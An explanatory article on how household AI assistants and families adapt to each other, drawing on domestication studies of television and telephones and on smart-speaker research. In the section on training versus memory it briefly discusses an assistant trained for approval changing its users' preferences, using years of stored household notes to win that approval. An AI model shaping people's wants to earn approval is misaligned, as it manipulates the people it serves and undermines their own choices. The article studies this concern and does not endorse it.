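# How long-lived household AI assistants reshape the preferences they are meant to serve

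## Household assistants and the preferences they learn from

A household assistant is a computer system that a family shares at home and speaks or types to in ordinary language. It answers questions, plays music, controls the lights and heating, keeps the calendar and orders groceries. To do these jobs well, it has to work out what the people in the house want, almost entirely from what they ask for, which suggestions they accept, what they correct, how they rate its answers, and what they let pass without comment. An assistant that stays for years also changes the family's routines, so it keeps learning from behaviour that it has partly shaped.

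In an invented example, Ellen and Dev Marsh, who have a fourteen-year-old son, Kit, and an eight-year-old daughter, Josie, put an assistant in their kitchen. In the first year it suggests a dinner for every weeknight, and the family accepts about two suggestions in five and corrects it daily. In the second year they accept three in five. By the end of the third they accept nearly all of them and correct the assistant perhaps once every two weeks, and nobody has touched the thermostat since spring. Judging by acceptances and corrections, the assistant's record of the family fits them better each year.

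The assistant may have learned what the family already wanted, starting with generic suggestions and then picking up that Dev dislikes fish and that Thursdays are rushed. The family may also have adapted to the assistant. Ellen used to cook slow dishes from her mother's notebook, which the assistant handled badly. She grew tired of correcting it, and the Marshes now eat, and may even prefer, the twenty-minute meals that it handles well. A rising acceptance rate shows that the suggestions and the family's behaviour have grown closer, but it doesn't show which of them changed, and most likely both did. Families also change for other reasons over three years. Kit is seventeen by the end and would have eaten differently anyway.

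### What household assistants can do in late 2026

Alexa+ is Amazon's successor to its Alexa voice assistant. It runs on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and is available through Echo speakers and displays, televisions, a phone app and a website. Amazon announced it in February 2025 and gave customers access gradually (Amazon, 2025). It opened to everyone in the United States on 4 February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). It costs $19.99 a month in the United States but is free for Amazon Prime members, and Rao (2026), in *Amazon is upgrading Alexa Plus with new features*, reports that Amazon made it free for all American Fire TV users in August. The Japanese launch on 29 October brought Alexa+ to thirteen countries, eleven of them still in early access, and Amazon plans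 to add more than ten others in 2027 (Amazon, 2026).

By December 2026 no household had lived with Alexa+ for two years, so no real family had reached the Marshes' third year. What researchers know about living with an assistant for that long comes from older and simpler devices.

Amazon's own figures show heavy use. When it introduced new devices in October, Amazon (2026) reported that "the new Alexa experiences", a phrase that may cover more than Alexa+, had hundreds of millions of users, who talk to Alexa two to three times more. In an undated guide for American customers, Amazon reports that people ask to be walked through recipes five times more and complete three times more purchases on its devices. These counts would rise whether the assistant served old wants better or gave people new habits, so they are as ambiguous as the Marshes' dinners.

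Memory is the most important feature for learning about a family. Alexa+ draws on what a customer has bought, listened to and watched, and customers can add facts of their own. In Amazon's example of a family dinner, the assistant can store that one parent loves pizza, the other avoids gluten and the daughter is vegetarian, and then suggest a recipe or restaurant that suits them all. Accounts differ on how freely it uses older conversations. Bonnett (2026), in *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On*, describes it applying details and preferences from days or weeks earlier, whereas according to Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+* it can recall earlier exchanges "when specifically asked". Amazon's description cannot cover every case, because the company also says that a passing remark about a sourdough starter can lead Alexa+ to recommend buying flour.

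Several people can share this memory. Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App* explains that adults in a home can use one account and one membership but have separate profiles. When someone who has registered their voice asks for music, the assistant chooses songs based on that person's listening; otherwise, it uses what the household has been playing. A household can restrict purchases to voices the system recognises, according to Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?*, and an undated Amazon feature list adds that children's profiles cannot buy by voice.

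Alexa+ also controls lights, locks and thermostats, and it will turn up the heating in response to a remark such as "I'm chilly." A customer can describe a routine aloud (coffee on at seven, bedroom lights up slowly, quiet music) and the assistant will set it up and run it. It can also spend money with nobody present. If a customer wants a $200 air purifier and sets a target price of $100, Alexa+ will buy it when the price falls below that, at any hour.

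The assistant may, without being asked, suggest leaving early because of traffic, mention that a gift is on sale, or propose additions to an order that has not shipped. These suggestions matter to the Marshes' puzzle because the assistant chooses which options the family responds to. If a family accepts one of three proposed dinners, the assistant learns something about the family's preferences among those three but very little about the dinners it didn't propose.

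Google sells a rival, Gemini for Home, which was still in early access in 2026. Once somebody turns it on, everyone in the home can use it, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. Google's introduction to its new speaker describes a "short-term memory" that keeps track of a discussion. That kind of memory would not, by itself, build up a record over years.

General personal agents are taking on many of the same chores. OpenAI made its agents, called Dots, available to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December 2026. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that they learn what matters to the user and "find ways to help before you ask", for example by noticing that a television bought weeks ago has dropped in price and requesting a refund once the owner approves. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus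 users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that American subscribers can approve purchases that a Dot proposes. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the wider release as a move against Muse, Meta's competing agent. An agent tied to one subscriber's account avoids some of the confusion of a speaker that a whole family talks to, but it can still change that subscriber's habits.

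### Preference, preference signal and alignment

A preference is what a person wants or would choose, as distinct from what they say or do on one occasion. Ellen may prefer home cooking on weeknights and still order pizza on a Tuesday when her train is late. A preference signal is observable behaviour from which an assistant infers preferences, including requests, acceptances, corrections, ratings and silence. The pizza order is a signal, and an assistant that mistook it for a preference would propose pizza the following Tuesday.

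Even a direct answer can be hard to interpret. Amazon points out that the Japanese word *daijōbu* can mean "I'm fine", "yes, please" or "no, thank you", depending on context. Silence is even harder to interpret, because someone who says nothing about a song may like it, not mind it, or have left the room.

Purchases seem to be firmer evidence of preferences, but they do not show whose preferences they reflect. In an undated account of its shopping recommendations, Amazon ranks shopping history among the most useful information it has, because it comes "directly from your choices". In one of its examples, a customer who keeps buying non-dairy milk sees more non-dairy products. A parent might make the same purchases because they like oat milk, because their child is lactose intolerant, or because they buy non-dairy milk for a lodger and drink ordinary milk at work. Repetition rules out a one-off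 guest but does not distinguish between these reasons, and only the parent who likes oat milk would welcome oat-milk ice cream for themselves.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people it serves want or what is good for them. Researchers disagree about which should be the target. On a simple definition, which is enough to start with, a household assistant is aligned with the Marshes to the extent that it acts on their preferences, which it can only estimate from their signals. But the assistant's behaviour and the family's preferences can come to match through a change in either, and this definition leaves open whether a match counts as alignment when the assistant produced it by changing the family's preferences.

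### Two ways of learning from feedback

An assistant can learn from many users, when a company trains the underlying model on their judgements, or from one household, when the assistant stores that household's habits in memory.

Training changes the model itself. A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how likely each possible reply is. In training from feedback, people judge the model's replies to many requests, for instance by picking the better of two or by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Engineers often train a second model to predict these judgements, so that it can score replies no person has seen. An algorithm then adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely, and the cycle repeats. The Marshes' thumbs-down is one of millions of judgements used to train a model that many households share.

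Amazon states in *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* that it uses customers' interactions with Alexa to train its machine learning models. As part of that work, employees or other reviewers, who are strangers to the family, examine a very small sample of interactions and may judge whether a reply was accurate, appropriate and properly personalised. When a customer clicks thumbs-down, Amazon keeps the transcript to help improve its services, which is a looser commitment than training the model on the rating.

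Household memory stores facts and patterns about one home and supplies them to the model with any later request they bear on, without changing the model's parameters. According to Amazon, if Alexa+ plays the wrong song called "Hello", the customer needs to correct it only once, and it will remember whether they meant Adele's or Lionel Richie's. Training on that single correction would hardly change a model trained on millions of people, but storing it in memory is enough to fix the mistake for that household.

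The two also differ in what a family can undo. Customers can view and edit the preferences that shape their shopping recommendations, so Ellen could remove an entry about quick dinners. If she deletes her voice recordings, Amazon may still keep other records to remember her preferences, and it may keep using systems it has already trained on the deleted data.

Arguments about assistants and preferences often conflate training with memory, but some depend on training, some on memory, and some on neither. People can change how they speak to a device, or come to want different things after living with one, even if the device learns nothing, as can happen with a television. An assistant can mistake an adapted habit for a taste, or blend four people into one profile, only if it has household memory or some other record of that particular home. The argument that training for satisfaction can reward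 changing the user depends on users' approval shaping the model's behaviour through training, which a stored note about Adele does not do. Memory could still make the problem worse, because a model trained to win approval could use three years of notes on a family to win it. If many families adapt in the same way, their adapted behaviour can also enter the training data and affect homes where nobody has adapted yet.

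### The assumption of fixed preferences

The simplest account of either kind of learning assumes that preferences stay fixed while the system learns and don't depend on what it does. Each signal about the Marshes' taste in dinners is then like a parcel's weight read from an unreliable scale. Some readings are too high and others too low, but the errors average out over enough readings, so more data always helps. Amazon describes Alexa+ in much this way when it promises that the more customers interact with it, the better it gets to know them.

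Designers can easily drop the requirement that preferences stay fixed. Amazon acknowledges that preferences sometimes change and invites customers to update them, and an engineer can make a system give more weight to recent behaviour than to old. It is harder to drop the requirement that preferences be independent of the assistant. If the assistant has changed what the family does or wants, recent behaviour may be what it has influenced most, and giving that behaviour extra weight can move the record further from what the family would have wanted without it. Amazon ends its guide by promising that Alexa+ does not require a household to change how it lives and "adapts to how you already do". This is plausible for the first week in a new home, but after three years the assistant may have had a part in everything the household already does.

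Assuming that an assistant doesn't change its users' preferences does little harm in brief encounters. Someone who asks a ticket machine for a train to Leeds wanted to go there before they reached the machine, and nothing it does in forty seconds is likely to change that. But a kitchen assistant makes small suggestions several times a day for years, and the family arranges other things around them. Ellen stops buying cookbooks, and the radio goes to a charity shop. Josie, who was eight when the assistant arrived, is now eleven and hardly remembers a weeknight when it didn't suggest dinner, so she may have no mature preference about dinner that predates the assistant. Researchers who studied televisions and telephones used the term "domestication" for the way a household fits a technology into its spaces, routines and values, and is changed in the process. A formal model of a long-lived assistant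 therefore has to let preferences depend partly on the assistant's actions.

### Expression change and preference change

Much of a family's adaptation to its assistant may be expression change, which is a change in how people ask or respond but not in what they want. For example, Kit still wants to hear the same Welsh band, but the assistant keeps mishearing its name, so he has learned to ask for a playlist that includes its songs.

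Preference change is a change in what people want. Dev used to listen to a half-hour news bulletin over breakfast. Then his assistant began offering a two-minute summary, which he accepted on busy mornings and eventually every morning. He now finds the full bulletin tedious and turns it off even in the car, where no assistant is choosing for him.

The two cases call for different responses. The record of Kit's listening is misleading, and better speech recognition would let him ask for the band again. It would change nothing for Dev, whose record accurately shows what he wants today. The open questions in his case are whether the assistant caused the change and whether he would mind if he thought about it. The two cases still look much alike in the assistant's log, because in both of them one request stops, another replaces it, and the corrections become less frequent. Expression change can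 also turn into preference change. After a year of hearing the thirty songs by other bands on his playlist, Kit may like them better.

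## How households took in television and the telephone

The researchers who first studied how families adapt to their devices relied on home visits and long conversations rather than logs. From 1987 to 1990, a group at Brunel University in London, including the media sociologists Roger Silverstone and David Morley, studied how families used their televisions, telephones, video recorders and computers. The group made case studies of twenty nuclear families but never published most of the studies, according to Haddon (2007), in *Roger Silverstone's legacies*. The project's lasting result was a theory of domestication. *Consuming Technologies* (Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley, 1992) applied the theory to all the media in the home, and *Television And Everyday Life* (Silverstone, 1994) developed it for television.

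The name compares a new device to a wild animal that people tame. A television arrives with meanings given to it by its designers and advertisers, and the household then has to work out where it belongs. The theory divides this work into four overlapping phases: appropriation, objectification, incorporation and conversion. To illustrate all four, suppose that Ellen Marsh's parents, Jean and Peter, bought a television in 1985.

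### One television set in four phases

Appropriation covers the thinking and bargaining that lead a household to acquire something. Peter wanted a big colour set for the football. Jean thought it an extravagance and agreed only after three weeks, on condition that they replaced the cooker first. In the shop's records, the purchase looks like the choice of one willing customer. Appropriation also includes imagining the device at home before buying it, although Silverstone's publications varied on whether imagination is a separate process.

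In objectification, a household places the device among its other things. Jean and Peter put the television in the living room, the only room they heated on weekday evenings, so anyone who wanted to be warm sat in front of whatever was on. Haddon (2006), in *The contribution of domestication research to in-home computing and media consumption*, points out that some parents keep televisions, telephones and computers in shared rooms so that they can watch over their children's use of them.

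Incorporation means fitting the device into daily routines. Jean moved the evening meal to half past five so it would be over before the news. Within a year Peter was switching the set on as he took off his coat, without knowing what was on. While households adapted to television, broadcasters were arranging their schedules around the routines of the homes they hoped to reach.

People may go without a service that doesn't fit their schedule. In the 1990s a British cable operator wanted to know why so few managers and professionals subscribed. Silverstone and Haddon found that their free time on weekdays often came in stretches too short for a film, but every package on sale included films. Judging by the subscription figures alone, these people would have seemed to have little interest in what cable offered.

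Conversion is the use of a device, on display or in conversation, to show outsiders something about the household. Jean discussed last night's *Coronation Street* with other mothers at the school gate. At work, Peter mentioned only the boxing, though he had watched *Coronation Street* too. *Television, Audiences and Cultural Studies* (Morley, 1992) retells an anthropologist's account of fishermen in Sri Lanka who bought televisions as signs of wealth although they had no electricity to run them. Worry about what the neighbours might think also led some British households, mainly middle-class ones, to refuse large screens or satellite dishes: "They'd think we're the type of people who watch TV all day!"

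Researchers don't all use the same names for the four phases. Lacey (2007), in *Home, Work and Everyday Life*, calls the first phase "commodification", and Silverstone adjusted the definitions over the years. The scheme is most useful as a list of things to ask about a particular home, which is roughly how Haddon (2016), in *Análisis de la domesticación y estudio sobre el uso*, recommends using it.

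### The moral economy of the household

Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley describe the household as a "moral economy". A household earns and spends money in the public economy, but its members decide what to buy, and who may use it and when, based on values that come from their own histories, beliefs and quarrels. The economy is "moral" because values guide these decisions, whether or not the values are good. In a study of middle-class Chinese families that Haddon discusses, some parents in small flats gave up television while a child did homework in the living room. A record of those evenings would show that the family hardly watched television. This was because the parents valued schoolwork, and it had little to do with their taste in programmes.

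In the theory, television and other media also have a "double articulation". A television is an object that people buy, place and show off, as they might a refrigerator, but a television is also a medium that carries programmes with meanings of their own. Programmes and advertisements give people ideas about how to live and what else to buy, which complicates the idea that a household judges its possessions by its own values. After some years, Jean and Peter may be judging their television, and much else in the house, partly by standards they picked up from it.

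Even so, Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley thought that households usually changed a device more than it changed them. They wrote that the home computer changed at least as often as the family's routines did, and "much more". They meant a change in its use and meaning, as when a computer that parents had bought for homework became a games console. Morley adds that many home computers ended up back in their boxes under the stairs. Parents had bought them as a kind of modern encyclopaedia and a sign that their children were ready for the future, then found that they lacked the know-how to make them useful. Such cases are good evidence that a family can resist a device. They are weaker evidence about devices that adjust to their users, because a home computer of that period did not adjust itself when a family lost interest in it.

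### Who held the remote control

Before the Brunel project, Morley had studied how families watched television together and published the results as *Family Television* in 1986. In the spring of 1985 he interviewed eighteen families in their homes in one part of south London. Each family had two adults and at least two dependent children. All were white and owned a video recorder, and most were working-class or lower-middle-class. Morley talked to the parents first and then usually brought in the children. Each interview lasted between one and two hours, and he transcribed the recordings in full. He returned to important points from different angles, and wives, husbands and children often interrupted to correct one another.

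The men generally decided what to watch. "We discuss what we all want to watch and the biggest wins," one father explained, adding that he was the biggest. None of the women used the remote control regularly. One daughter said her father kept two, one on each side of his chair, and several women complained that their husbands flicked through the channels while they were trying to follow a programme. Unemployed men whose wives had jobs were a little more likely to let the others watch what they liked and to record their own programmes for later. Morley concluded that control was tied more to being the breadwinner than to being male.

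Men said they liked to watch in silence and miss nothing, whereas women described talking, knitting or ironing in front of the set. Morley attributes the difference to home being a place of leisure for the men but of work for the women, even those with paid jobs. Several women most enjoyed watching a serial or a sad film alone, and one got up at around six on Sunday mornings to watch what her husband had recorded for her. Another felt guilty if she pressed for her own choice, because her husband and sons all wanted something else. Few of the women worked the video recorder themselves. Ann Gray, who studied women and video recorders in the same period, suggested that some had cultivated a "calculated ignorance" because learning to set the timer would have given them another chore.

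Suppose a meter had recorded one such home for a week and showed twelve hours of sport in the evenings and one hour of a serial early on Sunday. Anyone who took those hours as a measure of preference would conclude that the whole family loved sport, including the woman, since she was in the room for most of it. The record would be accurate, and it could predict the next week's viewing very well because the same man would be holding the remote control, but the conclusion about what the woman wanted to watch would be wrong.

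Morley sets out four assumptions that audience researchers make when they treat meter records as evidence of viewers' choices. One is that the meter detects watching, although it usually detects only that the set is on or that somebody is present. In surveys he cites, 50 and 64 per cent of viewers said they usually did something else while the television was on, and some homes left it on all day as background.

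They also assume that a person who turns on the set wants the programme that appears. The German scholar Hermann Bausinger described a husband who came home in a rage and switched on the television because he wanted to see and hear nothing. He also described a mother who sat through a sports review that bored her so that she could be with her eldest son.

The remaining assumptions, that each viewer chooses individually and that the same choice means the same thing whoever makes it, do not always hold. Much family viewing is "enforced", in that people put up with somebody else's programme rather than leave the room. Watching the same quiz may also mean different things for two people if one turned down a concert and the other could not afford to go out.

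Engineers in the ratings industry responded by developing a "passive people-meter", a camera-like device that recognised who was sitting in front of each set. It corrected one error by distinguishing the father from the daughter, but it could not record that the daughter had wanted a different channel.

Interviews can also misrepresent what people watch. The men in Morley's study said they preferred factual programmes, but large surveys of the time found many men watching fiction, so some of his interviewees may have been protecting their reputations. Morley accepts that he collected accounts of viewing and did not observe it, but argues that someone staring at a screen may be fascinated or bored, and that asking them is usually the best way to find out which.

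### When refusing a telephone becomes costly

Households have also had to agree on rules for the telephone. Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley noted that teenagers used it to build a circle of friends and mothers used it to keep up with relatives, while families worried about bills and unwelcome calls. Early British case studies found people trying to control both outgoing calls, which cost money, and incoming ones, which came at bad moments. Haddon included questions about this in a survey of five European countries to see how widespread it was. Cost was an issue across the social spectrum, and members of a household complained about one another's calls and tried to limit them. Later research suggested that the same was true of mobile phones. The length of a call may therefore reflect household disputes about cost more than how much the caller wanted to say.

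Children's phone use involves still more people. For the project Net Children Go Mobile, researchers in nine European countries held interviews and focus groups with children about smartphones and tablets, and also interviewed parents, teachers and youth workers. A companion survey tracked how many children had the devices and what they did with them. Describing the study, Haddon explains that parents often pay some or all of the costs of a child's phone, and that adults intervene because of long-standing worries about children and technology. A child's phone use therefore partly reflects what adults will pay for and allow.

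Adults may come to depend on a technology once they have arranged their lives on the assumption that it will be available. Haddon reports that this feeling of dependence was common across the British studies, first on the fixed telephone and later on mobile phones and email. People found it hard to imagine going back, and felt a breakdown as a shock or a deprivation. Haddon describes them as "locked in", much as people become locked into travelling by car.

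An invented group of eight friends shows how this can happen to someone who never wanted the device. In 1997 two of them have mobile phones, and on Wednesday the group agrees where to meet on Friday. By 2000 seven have phones and fixing a place in advance seems unnecessary, so they decide by text message at seven on Friday evening. Carol, the eighth, dislikes mobile phones and had managed well without one. She either misses the evening or has to ask somebody to ring her at home. After a month of this she buys a phone, and within a year she is sending two hundred messages a month.

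Carol may still want what she wanted in 1997, which is to see her friends without carrying a phone. She could do that then, but by 2000 she had to carry a phone or miss her friends. The telephone company's records show a reluctant customer becoming a keen one, but choices only reveal what a person prefers among the options available at the time, and Carol's options had changed. If she could choose for the whole group, she might well go back to deciding on Wednesdays where to meet. Her calls and messages can't show this, because nobody ever offered her that choice.

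Carol's wants and her way of stating them could both have stayed the same, so her case involves neither preference change nor expression change. Some people who buy a phone under pressure come to love it, and most users gain something from being easy to reach. The British interviews show that many people felt dependent, but they don't measure how much people would have lost by refusing a phone.

A similar loss of alternatives can occur within one home. By the third year, Ellen Marsh has got out of the habit of planning meals, so when she accepts the assistant's suggestion at twenty to six, she does so partly because she has no other dinner planned.

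### Revisions and criticisms

The first accounts of domestication focused on the period around a purchase. Later researchers followed devices for longer and found that domestication never ended. People who worked from home moved their equipment from room to room as their children grew and needed space, and retirement led people to rethink what they owned. Domestication can also go backwards, as it did for the computers that ended up under the stairs.

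The domestication of technology also happens outside the home. In the 1980s boys developed their interest in computers at school, in clubs and in gaming arcades as well as in their bedrooms. Researchers in Trondheim, Norway, studied computer hackers in their meeting places and wrote about how Norway as a country had domesticated the car. Portable phones made it hard to look only at the home, since much of what people do with them depends on friends and colleagues elsewhere.

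Critics object that this research covers very few homes. Morley studied eighteen and the first Brunel project twenty. So little of the Brunel material was published that many commentators know only one of its families. Defenders reply that small studies serve a different purpose from surveys. Hynes, in a thesis on how Irish households took up the internet, chose to study only sixteen because earlier Irish research had been broad and general.

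Critics doubted that Morley's pattern would turn up in every family. He agreed, and claimed only that it was likely in families of the type he had interviewed. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but eighteen families from one district can't show how common the pattern was, even among similar families elsewhere. The interviews are much better evidence that recorded hours of viewing don't always reflect preferences, since a few clear cases are enough to show that.

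Another complaint is that the phrase "moral economy of the household" makes a family sound like a single unit with one set of values. Some of the early British work did stress families' collective identity. But the fieldwork also closely examined arguments over rules and access, and Silverstone and Morley called households "conflictful" and "contradictory." The criticism applies more to the phrase than to the research. It is still a useful warning to anyone, such as a designer of shared devices, who might write about what "the household" likes.

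The theory may also credit users with too much power. A researcher who observes a family at home sees them talk over programmes, bend the rules and use gadgets in unexpected ways, but doesn't see broadcasters and manufacturers deciding what to offer them. Silverstone and Morley anticipated this problem when they warned against romanticising the audience's freedom: "There is a difference between power over a text and power over an agenda." For example, a family can mock a quiz show without having any say in whether another one is made.

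Others have since called for more attention to how technologies affect their users. Silverstone came to describe the relationship as a two-way process, the idea behind the later term "mutual domestication". In these replies, they largely concede the point, which makes the theory more convincing.

### Routines, meanings and causes

The British researchers' most thorough studies combined interviews, observation and time-use diaries. The researchers asked people to draw maps of their homes and diagrams of their social networks, listed every device in the house and went through the family budget. Such studies can show that a meal moved to an earlier hour, who objected and what the change meant to each person. They can also reveal reasons that usage figures leave out, as they did for the professionals who had no time for films.

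These methods can't measure how much of a change the device caused. That requires an estimate of what the same people would have done without it, which quantitative studies of television's effects get by comparing places or people with different access to television. An ethnographer usually meets a family that already owns the device and has to rely on their memories of earlier years. According to Haddon, domestication researchers mostly leave it to other kinds of study to prove that people's use of time has changed, and examine how people live with such changes.

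The difficulty is greater because much else was changing at the same time. By 1992, according to Morley, cinema attendance in Britain had been falling for thirty years and around 60 per cent of households had a video recorder. Over the previous two decades, households had also become smaller, divorce had risen and many more married women had taken paid work. Each of these changes could alter how a family spent its evenings, even without a new television. An interviewer who visited Jean in 1986 could have learned that the family now ate at half past five and that she blamed the television. But the new mealtime could also have been due to Ellen, who had started school that autumn and was coming home hungry.

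## How families and voice assistants adapt to each other

Smart speakers, the voice-controlled devices that Amazon and Google began selling in the 2010s, gave researchers a dated record of what each person asked for, which Jean and Peter's television could not provide. Google lets customers download a history of their commands, and researchers have compared these histories with what families say in interviews. Others have put recorders in people's homes to hear how they talk to and about a speaker.

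In the studies, people adapt to voice assistants by changing how they word requests, the range of things they ask for and their household routines. These changes are documented well enough, though unevenly. People may also come to want different things, but the evidence for this is only suggestive. Nearly all of this research concerns older smart speakers, which respond to short commands and can't hold much of a conversation.

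### Learning to be understood

Garg and Sengupta (2020), in *He Is Just Like Me*, collected the Google Home histories of 18 American families and interviewed the parents and children separately. The histories contained 38,465 commands from 34 adults and 25 children, and covered an average of 58 weeks per family. Each person had a profile, so the researchers could tell who gave each command.

Many of the children had trouble being understood at first. When one ten-year-old asked for Justin Bieber, Google Home recognized the name as "Juxter" and offered a radio mix called Juxter Now. His father repeated the request with exaggerated vowels, and the boy copied him. Most children needed this kind of help only for the first two or three months, by which time they had learned to shorten their sentences, speak up and exaggerate certain sounds. The logs didn't capture conversations between parent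 and child, so Garg and Sengupta inferred help when both gave the same command within five minutes. They will have missed any coaching that happened out of the device's range.

The children in four families never got past this stage and kept repairing about 80 per cent of their commands until the logs ended. Parents in all four families said their children raised their voices to make the speaker understand. Parents in two of them also noticed their children starting to use an aggressive tone with other people. One mother said that her five-year-old shouted when she wasn't listening, because shouting worked on Google. She may be right, but five-year-olds shouted at their mothers before smart speakers existed, and there are no recordings of this child from before his family bought one.

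Recordings from Germany show in more detail what people were adapting to. Habscheid, Hector and Hrncal (2025) studied eight households in *Linguistic Practices as a Means of Domesticating Voice-Controlled Assistance Technologies*. When somebody said the speaker's wake word, such as "Alexa", their recorder saved the three minutes before and the three minutes after. It deleted everything else. In six of the homes, they recorded for three or four weeks after the speaker arrived and again three or four months later. They collected almost 31 hours of audio from all eight.

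Exchanges went most smoothly when people said the wake word, made one short request and waited for the answer. People usually had to repeat the wake word before a follow-up question, and they could seldom use a pronoun to refer to the previous answer. Beate, a retired official, responded to a weather forecast with a satisfied "hm-hm". Most people would have taken this as a sign to stop, but the assistant went on to give her more information.

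*Joint journeys* (Hector, 2025), also based on recordings in German homes, calls the overall process mutual accommodation. Users fit their language to the device's constraints, while its personalisation features fit the device to them. Hector's doctoral thesis, *Smart Speaker im Dialog* (2025), adds that people were good at distinguishing talk meant for the device from talk meant for each other. A thank-you or complaint that sounded as if it was for the device was sometimes meant for somebody else in the room. This is some evidence that people keep their adapted speech for the device, but it doesn't settle whether young children do.

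People also change their pronunciation for voice assistants. According to Speech Technology's *Not-So-Natural Language* (2024), researchers at the University of California, Davis, found that adults and children spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to a device than to a person, and that children raised their pitch more. In *Stylizing the Ideal User*, a Turkish speaker in Germany told Leblebici that he deliberately changed how he pronounced a non-German name when speaking to his assistant.

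People use bare nouns and imperatives with one another when they are busy, so a short, blunt command to a voice assistant is not enough to show adaptation. Habscheid and colleagues point out that linguists have looked for a special way of speaking to computers since the 1980s without establishing that there is one. To detect a change, a researcher needs the same person's earlier requests. Where those exist, the evidence for changed wording is strong, but most of it is evidence of expression change, as with the ten-year-old who learned to stretch his vowels but wanted Justin Bieber both before and after.

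### What people ask for, and when they stop asking

The adults in Garg and Sengupta's study used their voice assistants mainly to play music and control devices such as lights and thermostats. They tried new kinds of request throughout the study, but few became habits. Of all adult use, 80 per cent fell within 13 of the 29 categories the researchers defined. An earlier study of whole households found that use settled down after the first few days.

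One reason may be that people don't know what else they can ask for. Paay, Kjeldskov and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Ethnography of Home Use of Digital Personal Assistants*, analysed 3,542 online reviews and comments about smart speakers and drew attention to their "invisible" interface. A speaker without a screen has no menu to browse, so its owners can easily miss features. A family that never asks for a recipe may not want one, or may not know that the speaker can read recipes aloud.

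Children's habits changed more. In one family, a girl who was six at the time of the study used the speaker mainly for games and personal questions until week 52, then turned to music and controlling devices. Her thirteen-year-old brother moved from games to alarms, reminders and the weather at about the same time. Both children had also grown a year older, and researchers can't use a log to separate the effect of age from the effect of living with the speaker.

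The same family had not used the speaker from week 5 to week 30. The mother said they had doubted its usefulness, worried about it listening to them, and kept it unplugged for many weeks, but were "hooked" by the time of the interview. The 18 families averaged 15 weeks in which nobody used the speaker. Some were on holiday or had visitors, some had lost interest, and some were deliberately taking a break from technology, but these reasons all look the same in a log. These figures probably understate how often people give up on the speaker, because Garg and Sengupta only accepted families with a child who actively used it.

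Mascheroni (2024), in *A New Family Member or Just Another Digital Interface?*, avoided this problem by not requiring families to own a speaker. Researchers visited 20 families in and around Milan, each with a child aged eight or under, in three waves between November 2021 and January 2023. Nine families owned and used a speaker, two had abandoned one, and in two more the children used one only at their father's home. Families generally used their speakers less as the novelty faded. Mascheroni learned this from interviews rather than logs, so the size of the decline is unclear.

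One mother, Pamela, said her family used its voice assistant less because its music library was limited and it often misunderstood them. Her six-year-old had begun by asking it what the biggest animal in the world was. The family now asked such questions only very occasionally, for example which animal was the stinkiest.

Another mother, Letizia, had bought an Amazon Echo so that her five-year-old, Lodovico, would stop taking her phone to play songs. She later hid the speaker in a drawer because they fought constantly over the music, it disturbed her that he talked to the Echo as if another person were in the house, and he had started giving her orders as well. Lodovico wanted to flush it down the toilet because it kept playing the wrong songs. The other family that gave up did so over privacy. Someone who knew only that the requests had stopped could not infer any of these reasons.

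Some people do find more uses over time. For *Externalized Domestication* (2020), Brause and Blank interviewed twelve speaker users in the summer of 2018 and identified six kinds of use beyond convenience and entertainment: companionship, self-control and productivity, help with sleeping, health care, peace of mind, and making a home more accessible. Susan, who lived alone, talked to her speaker to hear a voice in the house. Emily used hers to time five minutes of concentrated work, and Peter wrote a program for his to keep track of his pills. The interviews show how varied use can become, but Brause and Blank found their interviewees largely through online groups for speaker owners, and seven of the twelve considered themselves good with technology, so the Milan families are probably a better guide to typical use.

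### Routines built around a speaker

For about a year, Adam, another of Brause and Blank's interviewees, had said "good night, house" to his speaker every night. The speaker then turned off the downstairs and outdoor lights, the amplifiers and anything still streaming, and turned on the bedroom lights. Peter's wife could add to the shopping list by voice while he was on his way to the shop. Peter had also put an Echo in the home of an 89-year-old friend who often fell, so she could call him for help.

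Nine of the twelve used their speakers to link rooms, devices or homes in ways like these. Brause and Blank argue that the four phases of domestication don't capture this, because researchers devised them for one device at a time. They propose adding a process called "externalisation", which they define as the effect that networked devices have on one another's domestication. Andrew, for instance, had planned to buy one or two speakers but bought more so that he could keep listening to podcasts as he moved from room to room.

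A father in Garg and Sengupta's study bought a Google Home to play music, and later added a thermostat, lights, a fan and a security system that worked with it. He said he couldn't imagine managing them all without voice commands. Parents in 11 of the 18 families acknowledged that they depended on the speaker. Such families may be locked in, much as Carol and her friends were with their mobile phones, so their continued use of the speaker may be weak evidence that they would choose it again.

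One person's new routine may require somebody else to change. In the Milan homes, fathers usually set up the accounts and the connected lights. Sara said that if she used the wall switches by mistake, Alexa stopped responding to light commands and her husband got angry. Another family gave up on voice-controlled lighting because the mother kept using the switch. By the third wave of visits, only Sara's family still routinely controlled its lights by voice.

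Parents also used speakers to manage their children. Parents in five of Garg and Sengupta's families used a function called "repeat after me" to have Google Home tell a child to do something, and the child would obey. One couple used it when their son refused to eat fruit and vegetables. Another father got his child to tidy their room this way but felt uneasy, because he thought he should be able to persuade the child himself.

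Interviews and logs together leave little doubt that families formed these routines. They are weaker evidence of what the speaker caused, because some people bought a speaker to have the routine. Four of Garg and Sengupta's families, for example, wanted a single way to control smart appliances they already owned or planned to get.

### Attachment and changed wants

Young children often treated their speakers as people. A five-year-old told Garg and Sengupta that Google Home liked blue and apples, as he did, and that he missed it when he was away. A six-year-old with mild depression and anxiety named the speaker in her room Ella, after her best friend, who had died in a road accident. Children over seven were more inclined to test the device and call it stupid when it failed.

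In Milan, five-year-old Alessandro asked Alexa who its mummy and daddy were. He learned that engineers had invented it and decided that not having parents was normal for it. Adults also used human terms, usually when something went wrong. One mother said that Alexa didn't understand her and probably hated her. Mascheroni nevertheless concludes that families mostly saw the speaker as another media device. Those who saw it as a companion, mainly the younger children, put it on a level with a pet or a toy.

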